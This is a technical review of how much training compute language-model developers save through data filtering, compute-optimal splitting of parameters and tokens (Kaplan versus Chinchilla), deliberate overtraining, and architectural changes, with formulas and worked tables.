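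Developers have continued to improve their filters since DCLM, but the compute needed to test them is a major obstacle. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead took a model near the end of its training and trained it on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the text being tested, which took about 110 hours. They used this test to choose examples for training a new classifier, then used the classifier to filter FineWeb down to about one trillion English tokens. Models trained on the filtered text scored higher on benchmarks than models trained on the original FineWeb.

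C doesn't include the compute used for filtering, but adding it would barely reduce the saving. Wang and colleagues estimated that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a language model takes about 6,000 H100 hours, the same as five of those small training runs. A simple word-based classifier needs no H100s and takes about 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors. Developers can also reuse the filtered text to train many models.

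### Benchmark scores and loss

The saving from a classifier depends on which examples it learns from and how researchers measure performance. Li and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 38.3 on CORE without a classifier, 41.0 with the question-and-answer pages as the classifier's good examples, and 35.7 with Wikipedia articles instead. Selecting pages that resemble an encyclopedia lowered the benchmark score, although such pages would probably help the model predict Wikipedia text.

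Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Saada and colleagues, which found that classifier filtering can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. A filter could therefore have a several-fold compute-equivalent gain on benchmarks but none on loss, so estimates of algorithmic progress based on perplexity would leave out the benchmark gain.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain DCLM's results. Li and colleagues searched the training text for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, the sentence-completion benchmark, and removed the matches. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag. But a classifier trained on questions and answers may still select for text that resembles the benchmarks in form, and some of its gain may not extend to other uses.

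### Why the saving shrinks when text runs short

Filtering improves the average token but leaves fewer of them. Suppose a pool has P tokens, a filter keeps a share s of them, and a kept token teaches the model as much as q average tokens from the pool. As long as training needs fewer than sP tokens, the filter reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of q, and the factor stays the same as models grow. After that the model has to repeat the filtered text. If repetition stops helping after R passes, the filtered text can provide at most

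q × s × P × R

tokens' worth of learning, while the whole pool can provide P × R. The filter keeps its advantage at unlimited compute only if q × s is greater than 1. But the average token in the pool has a value of 1 by definition, so q × s can exceed 1 only if the discarded text does more harm than good.

Mohri and colleagues tested this by training models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of unfiltered Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. Because the samples were small, they had enough compute to keep training long after the models had seen all the text. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic educational text.

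On the sample of 670 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered text with the output of each of the five filters in the table above. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version. For the 15-million-parameter model, it never gave a lower loss than the text filtered by any of the three single rules or the full RefinedWeb rules, even after 100 billion tokens of training. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so they also tried a version with 100 million, and the unfiltered text still gave a lower loss.

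For larger samples, they compared the unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb rules. The crossing point moved quickly. These are approximate figures for the 1-billion-parameter model, with compute calculated as 6ND:

| Tokens in the sample | Passes before unfiltered text wins | Tokens trained on | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
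| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

A sample 15 times larger needed about 150 times the compute to reach the crossing. Larger models reached it in fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model did not reach it on the 10-billion-token sample.

Model size matters because a small model has no room to spare for junk. Mohri and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If its rank r is the number of independent patterns it can store, the lowest error it can reach is

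σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

where the σ values, in descending order, measure how much each of the ρ patterns contributes. When r is smaller than ρ, junk patterns compete with useful ones and the model has to leave some out. Once r reaches ρ, only the noise remains, and the junk costs nothing in accuracy. The proof assumes that the inputs for different tasks never overlap, which is only roughly true of web text.

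Experiments with deliberately bad text are consistent with this. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the 670-million-token sample. This hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but at 330 million parameters, most of the mixtures beat the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens, presumably because words on the same topic still appeared together. False statements that look like reliable text could do harm, but in a search for pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

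The paper's abstract concludes that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached a less extreme version of this conclusion for models that match images with captions. It compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the 10% whose captions best matched their images. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was 7.5 percentage points more accurate. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the full set was more accurate. By then, the model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, while the model trained on the full set had seen each pair fewer than four times.

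Goyal and colleagues described this loss of value with a formula. The error after n examples is y = a × nᵇ + d, where b is negative and a more negative b means more useful data. They assumed that repetition weakens b by a constant proportion:

bₖ₊₁ = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of times the model has already seen the example, and τ is the number of repeats that halves its usefulness. Filtered data starts with a better b but repeats more often, so its advantage shrinks as training continues. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. With the pairs ranked by another scoring model, keeping 10–20% was best for a run of 32 million examples, and keeping 40% was best for 640 million. The crossing point of 35 passes does not apply to language models, because these image models learn by comparing examples with one another, so they get more out of each repeat.

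Fang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over a RefinedWeb-style dataset ten times as large, so both models trained on the same number of tokens. The repeated, strictly filtered text produced the better model at every compute budget they tried, up to about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP (a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens).

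This result required doubling the weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages it from memorizing its training text. At the usual setting, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline reduced the largest model's score from 55.0 to 48.9. With twice the weight decay, the score fell only to 52.3. Repetition removed only part of the gain from filtering.

The results are compatible because the experiments stop at different points. Fang and colleagues gave the larger dataset a single pass, while Mohri and colleagues repeated both datasets until neither improved. On the 10-billion-token sample, the 1-billion-parameter model needed about ten passes over the unfiltered text before it overtook the filtered text, so a test that ended after one pass would have shown the filtered text ahead. Fang and colleagues expected that when data is much scarcer than compute, repeating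 the larger dataset a few times would work better than repeating the smaller one many times. Their larger dataset had already passed the RefinedWeb filtering rules, so their experiment supports a strict filter over a loose one but does not test raw web text.

A filter can also lose its advantage before the filtered text runs out. Wang and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion training tokens, but FineWeb did better on HellaSwag and two other benchmarks after 380 billion. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so repetition cannot be the main reason. Educational pages may cover too little of the everyday knowledge that these benchmarks test.

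### What this means for frontier models

DCLM was designed so that small experiments could guide larger ones. Across ten curation methods, scores at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with scores at 6.9 billion. But Li and colleagues enlarged the pool in proportion to the training run, so at every scale there were about 57 tokens of raw text for each training token. A filter could keep less than 2% of the pool and still leave enough text to train on with almost no repetition. The experiments show that a better filter tends to stay better while text is plentiful, but they don't test what happens when compute grows faster than the supply of text.

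But frontier models, the largest that the leading companies train, use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining, according to Mohri and colleagues. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would have about 2 trillion parameters and use about 41 trillion tokens. DCLM's entire pool is only about six times that size. The run would need about 11 passes over DCLM-Baseline, slightly more than Fang and colleagues tested, and a model trained past the compute-optimal point would need more. It would need far fewer passes over text filtered only by the RefinedWeb rules, which keep 13% of the pool, or about 31 trillion tokens.

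Counting passes over the whole dataset also understates repetition. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of DCLM-Baseline when they built it from a medium-sized pool of Common Crawl data, and 83% when the pool was 20 times as large. A single pass through the larger version therefore trains the model on many pages several times.

Mohri and colleagues estimated that unfiltered text would beat text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules only near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of that frontier run. They extrapolated their crossing points to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways. The first assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, so a run of that size would have about 17 trillion parameters and make about 42 passes over the pool. The second assumes only four passes, which would require about 170 trillion parameters. The two estimates agree closely, but both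 extend a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger.

The threshold applies only to the RefinedWeb rules. A stricter filter leaves less text to train on, so it should lose its advantage at lower compute. A looser filter should overtake it first, and unfiltered text should do so only at much higher compute. Developers of frontier models are more likely to have to decide how strictly to filter than whether to filter.

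A multiplier measured on small models with plentiful text is therefore more an upper limit than a forecast for a frontier run on the same pool. If DCLM's text saves a factor of 3 at 10²² FLOP, the saving at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is probably smaller, and no published experiment has measured it at that scale. A small experiment can predict the saving better if researchers shrink the pool along with the model, so that the small model repeats text as often as the large one would. Developers can delay the shortage by adding text from outside the pool, such as newer web pages, licensed books and synthetic data. The saving from filtering then depends partly on how fast they can find or make more text.

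## How much was gained by dividing compute better between parameters and tokens?

Developers can also save compute, without changing the text or the model recipe, by better dividing a compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D. With the compute-optimal split, the best-known large models of 2020 to 2022 would have needed about 1.6 to 3 times less training compute. Published estimates of the gain range from 1.25× to 4×, and one published formula gives 11× at GPT-3's budget. The estimates differ mostly because researchers start from different allocations and use different constants in the scaling law.

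### Two rules for the same budget

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. They looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget C. They found that the number of parameters N should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens D as C^0.27, and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

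GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, and each was trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different rule in 2022, using three methods. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the best run at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted their scaling law to all the runs. The three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2-fold each for ten times the compute, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

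Chinchilla was trained to test the rule. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on all but four of 62 tasks from a benchmark collection called BIG-bench. Some of this improvement may have come from other differences, because Chinchilla also had a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of the same text sources. The two runs alone also can't show how much compute the new split saved, which has to be calculated from the scaling law.

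### Why the Kaplan rule was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected the method one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. This is how the exponent for N changed:

| Method, with each correction added to the ones above | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
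|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the original method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

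Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises from near zero. The original experiments used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models would ideally have finished training before the warmup ended, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. This made the best number of tokens at low compute look too high, so the number of tokens seemed to grow slowly with compute while model size seemed to grow fast.

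The tuning step had a similar cause. The original experiments processed about 524,000 tokens between updates, so small compute-optimal models got only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this mathematically, which is why they recommended an exponent of 0.73 rather than the 0.88 their uncorrected data gave.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate later in training, explained why their exponent differed from the earlier one found by Kaplan and colleagues, but it turned out to have little effect on the exponent. In the last row of the table, Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup and still reproduced the Chinchilla exponent, although decay did lower the loss.

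Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same answer with algebra. They found that total parameters and non-embedding parameters are related by approximately

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. Between these two models the total grows about 180-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 1,000-fold. Anyone who leaves out embeddings will therefore think that the best model size grows much faster with compute than it does.

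Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in the Kaplan size range, left out the embedding parameters, and fitted a new power law. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants, which is close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

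The two studies give different weight to the uncounted parameters partly because they started from different numbers. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which already included the batch-size correction, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. All of these errors shrink as models grow, because embeddings become a negligible share of the parameters, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and tuning matters less. The Kaplan rule failed because it was extrapolated from models so small that these errors were large.

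### Deriving the optimal split

The scaling law gives the best allocation directly. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss depends only on N once the budget is fixed:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the parameter penalty A/N^α but leaves less compute for tokens, so the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the slope with respect to N is zero, which gives the condition

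αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. With the constants Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the exponents are 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens.

The same algebra gives the compute-equivalent gain of moving from any allocation to the optimum. Call the part of the loss above E the reducible loss. At the optimum, the parameter penalty makes up β/(α+β) of it and the data penalty makes up α/(α+β). Now suppose that a developer with the same budget builds a model u times the optimal size and trains it on 1/u times the optimal number of tokens. The parameter penalty changes by a factor of u^(−α) and the data penalty by u^β, so the reducible loss rises by the factor

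R = (β × u^(−α) + α × u^β)/(α + β)

For well-allocated models, reducible loss falls with compute as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β), or 0.178 with the refitted constants. A well-allocated model can therefore match the developer's loss with less compute, and the saving is

M = R^(1/γ)

Small errors in choosing model size waste little compute. With the refitted constants, a model twice the optimal size needs about 19% more compute to reach the same loss, while one ten times the optimal size needs about 5.6 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times their estimate of the optimal size needed at most 20% more compute.

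### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3 was trained with 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. With the refitted constants, its parameter and data penalties add up to a reducible loss of 0.191. The best split of that compute would have been 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, for a reducible loss of 0.175. The ratio of the two losses, R, is 1.093, and raising it to the power 1/0.178 gives a compute saving of 1.6×.

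GPT-3 did not follow the Kaplan rule exactly. In the units of Kaplan and colleagues, the rule is N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73, with C in petaflop/s-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For GPT-3's budget it prescribes about 518 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for only 101 billion tokens. The saving from moving to the optimum therefore depends on which of the two allocations one starts from:

| Starting allocation | Published Chinchilla constants | Refitted constants |
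|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI did: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| What the Kaplan rule prescribed: 518 billion parameters, 101 billion tokens | 11× | 5.5× |

The gain from the same correction thus ranges from 1.6× to 11× for one model. On a log scale, that is 5% to 24% of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field.

The choice of constants changes the estimate of how much a lack of text raised GPT-3's loss. The published constants (α = 0.34, β = 0.28, A = 406.4, B = 410.7) give GPT-3 a data penalty of 0.25, almost twice the refitted value of 0.13. They also put the optimum at 25 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, or 87 tokens per parameter.

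Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. Correcting only the rounding lowers the savings from 3.0× to 2.4× and from 11× to 8.4×. The refit is the better guide because it describes the data more closely and implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with the original paper's two other methods. The original constants implied about 70.

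The bottom row of the table is less certain than the top row for another reason. Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule in terms of the compute a run would need with very small batches, and a run at their recommended batch size uses twice that. If we account for this difference, the rule prescribes 312 billion parameters and 168 billion tokens for GPT-3's budget, and the savings fall to 5.8× and 2.9×.

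The formula is also unreliable for very large models trained on very little text, such as the 518-billion-parameter allocation, which has only 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because their losses were far higher than the formula could explain. A developer who followed the Kaplan rule exactly might therefore have wasted even more compute than the table indicates.

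### What the published figures compare

In the first version of their study, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 2× to 4×. Its appendix gives 1.75× for models at the scale of GPT-2 and 4× at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. The conference version gives lower figures, 1.25× to 1.6×. For each compute budget, Ho and colleagues took the lowest loss predicted by the Kaplan law and calculated how much compute it would take to reach that loss under the Chinchilla law. Their description suggests that they used each law's own loss predictions. If so, the comparison also reflects differences in training text and tokenizers between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies, which are unrelated to allocation.

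They justified the Kaplan baseline by noting that GPT-3 and PaLM trained on about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, which they considered close to the Kaplan recommendation. But at GPT-3's compute budget, the Kaplan rule gives 0.2 tokens per parameter, or 0.5 on the more lenient reading, so OpenAI was already using several times more text per parameter than recommended.

Gundlach and colleagues put both allocations into the Chinchilla formula, which avoids the problem of mixing two studies' losses. They assumed that developers had followed the Kaplan rule exactly and derived a closed-form multiplier:

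M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's compute in 2023, this gives 3.7×, and at GPT-3's compute it gives the 11× in the table above. They used the rounded published constants, and the refit lowers their 3.7× to 2.4×. They acknowledged that nobody knows which rule many developers were using, so their estimate is the value of correcting the rule, which may differ from what developers gained.

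The models developers actually built give a better estimate of the gain. With the refitted constants, the optimal split would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-3, 1.7 for PaLM, 2.0 for Gopher and 2.9 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which was trained on only half a token per parameter. For the largest models of the period, the typical saving would have been about 2×. Smaller models probably gained less, because the Kaplan rule is nearly right at small scale.

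### An error that developers can correct only once

The closed-form multiplier grows with compute, which makes better allocation look like a source of continuing progress. These are the savings for a developer who follows the Kaplan rule at different budgets:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the rule | Tokens under the rule | Saving, published constants | Saving, refitted constants |
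|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 51 billion | 43 billion | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| 3.15 × 10²³ | 518 billion | 101 billion | 11× | 5.5× |
| 10²⁶ | 35 trillion | 480 billion | 130× | 39× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the Kaplan rule happens to agree with the Chinchilla optimum, so switching to the optimum saves no compute. Above that, the Kaplan rule makes models increasingly too large, so the saving grows with scale.

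But the saving grows only because the Kaplan rule wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow. Once a developer trains at the optimum, u and M both equal 1, and no other split of the same budget can lower the predicted loss. Suppose the developer then raises its compute by 4.1× a year, the historical trend that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The gain from allocation, measured against the Kaplan rule with the refitted constants, would rise by about 1.6× a year between GPT-3's budget and 10²⁶ FLOP, even if the developer never changed its method again.

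It is also doubtful that developers would have kept following the Kaplan rule as compute grew. Nobody has reported a model with 35 trillion parameters trained on 480 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their equations contradict one another at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and must break down at or before that point. This is less than three times GPT-3's compute, although they considered the exact value highly uncertain. A multiplier of 39× or 130× at 10²⁶ FLOP assumes that developers would have followed the rule far beyond the point where they were told to expect it to fail.

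Developers may still need to adjust the split slightly, because the best split depends on the text and the model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly equal rates on two other datasets, web pages and computer code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better text favored fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues did not find this effect on one of the same datasets, and suspected that the earlier result came from repeated text. If better curation doubled the best model size for a given budget, a developer who kept the old size would need only about 18% more compute to match one who switched to the new size. Later corrections should therefore save much less compute than the first one.

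### Training past the optimum on purpose

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget, but a company also has to run the model. Producing or reading one token takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper for every user. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, chose N and D to reach a target loss with the lowest total

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

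where D_inf is the number of tokens that the model will process for users over its lifetime. If D_inf is zero, the answer is the Chinchilla optimum. As D_inf grows, the best model becomes smaller and trains on more text.

One of their examples is a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. With the unrounded Chinchilla constants, the figures are roughly these:

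| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters, same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Compute for users (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes 16% more compute to train but reduces total compute for training and use by about 17%, according to Sardana and colleagues. With the refitted constants, the same switch would save more than a quarter. In another of their examples, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. A 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text then needs the least total compute, 28% less than the compute-optimal model.

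This only works if small models keep learning from very long training runs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, and at the highest ratios they tried for the others. But it fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios, so the formula overstates how much the last tokens reduce loss.

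Developers have moved a long way in this direction. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for training loss at a fixed budget. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion, whatever their size. The last column below uses the refitted constants to compare each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same predicted loss:

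| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 2.0× |
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 1.6× |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 1.0× |
| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 1.0× |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 1.7× |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 1.9× |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 5.5× |

By this measure, Meta allocated Llama 3 8B's training compute less efficiently than OpenAI had allocated GPT-3's. The formula predicts that a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 645 billion tokens, would have reached the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³, about 5.5 times as much. The true gap is probably wider, since the formula predicts too low a loss for training runs as long as Llama 3 8B's. But the larger model would need about four times as much compute to run. Llama 3 8B would save enough compute in use to offset its extra training after about 11 trillion tokens, or roughly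 three years at 10 billion tokens a day.

Overtraining small models can hide a large gain from better text or methods in estimates of algorithmic progress that use only training compute. Going from GPT-3's allocation to Llama 3 8B's raises the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 3.4, which would cancel an equally large gain from text or methods. Researchers could avoid this by converting each model's parameter and token counts into the compute that an optimal split would have needed for the same loss. This would remove the effects of both early undertraining and later overtraining from the comparison, but it would be least reliable for the smallest, longest-trained models, where the adjustment matters most.

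## When data and model changes are tested separately, which saves more compute?

Experiments avoid the selection bias in the published record, because the researchers choose the text, the recipe and the compute themselves. The two most relevant experiments cover different periods and reach different results. Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, changed the model, and attributed most of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to one architecture, the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han paired recipes and datasets from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025 newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Both results can be right, because the transformer was already in use by 2019.

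### Changing the model while the text stays the same

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the web dataset C4 and measured loss on held-out C4 text. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older version. For each swap, they calculated how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

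| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
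| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

Normalization keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a nonlinear step inside each layer.

A transformer with the older normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule all at once needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, whereas multiplying the gains from the separate changes gives 3.55 times. With the switch from the LSTM included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

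Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the small changes. The gain from the step from the LSTM to the early transformer is almost the same in both cases, at 6.1× (21.7 ÷ 3.55) and 5.9× (7.9 ÷ 1.33). Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Components that developers chose to work together lose more performance when only one of them changes.

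The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison. Curves fitted across many model sizes gave 1.33× for the small changes and 7.9× for the whole step from the LSTM, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs, they got 2.7× and 5.9×. Together, the small changes therefore cut compute by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7 at this scale. They could save more in ordinary use, because the test used passages of only 128 tokens and rotary encoding was designed for longer ones.

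### Gains that grow with compute

The 7.9× total is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field. Gundlach and colleagues also included rough figures from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these in raises the total to 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Data makes up a quarter of the 76× on a log scale, but that share combines a 3× gain measured by benchmark scores with a 7.9× gain measured by loss.

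The tokenizer figure is probably too high. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argued that it comes from comparing good practice with the unusually bad choice of using an English-only tokenizer on text in many languages. Byrnes found that compression differed by 0–15% between GPT-2's tokenizer and a recent one.

To explain the rest of the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

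LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Early transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute C:

C_LSTM/C = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

The last exponent is about 0.33, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It is about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 30× at 10¹⁷, 130× at 10¹⁹ and 1,300× at 1.3 × 10²², the compute the paper gives for a notable model in 2023. The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093, close to the early transformer's, so the newer components did not produce a similar gain that grows with scale.

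With this extrapolation, the revised version of the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or about 2.1× a year:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better allocation between parameters and tokens | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The first version, from November 2025, had a total of 6,930×. The 2.6× is roughly the measured 1.33× multiplied by the literature estimate of 2× for mixture-of-experts models.

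The first two rows are less independent than they look. Experiments on well-allocated models gave the combined gain of about 1,300×. Gundlach and colleagues then used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much of that gain a transformer would lose under the Kaplan rule. If the allocation gain is 2.4×, as the refitted constants imply, the architecture gain rises to about 550× and the total stays the same.

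### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The total for 2023 extends the fitted curves to about 65,000 times as much compute, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by ±25% while holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they changed the exponents without holding any measured loss fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this also changed the losses within the range they had tested.

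The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both architectures, and they used a one-layer LSTM because two layers did worse at every size. But they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. Better settings for large LSTMs would reduce the gap.

Because of these uncertainties, the unexplained remainder can't all be attributed to data. Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5. Better text could explain part of this factor, but it would disappear if the exponents differed by slightly more than estimated. The experiments could not detect a gain from better text because every model was trained on C4.

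### The baseline changes the rate of progress

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the method used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but not improving the method. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. If mixture-of-experts models always halve the compute needed by ordinary transformers, its efficiency relative to those transformers does not grow.

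In an estimate with an LSTM baseline, the share of progress attributed to model changes therefore rises every year that compute grows. A study that starts with transformers, such as Patel and Han's, excludes this effect entirely.

Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models, but this assumption may be wrong. These models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so they can have more parameters without using more operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues chose 2× because most of the comparisons they found gave a gain of that size or less.

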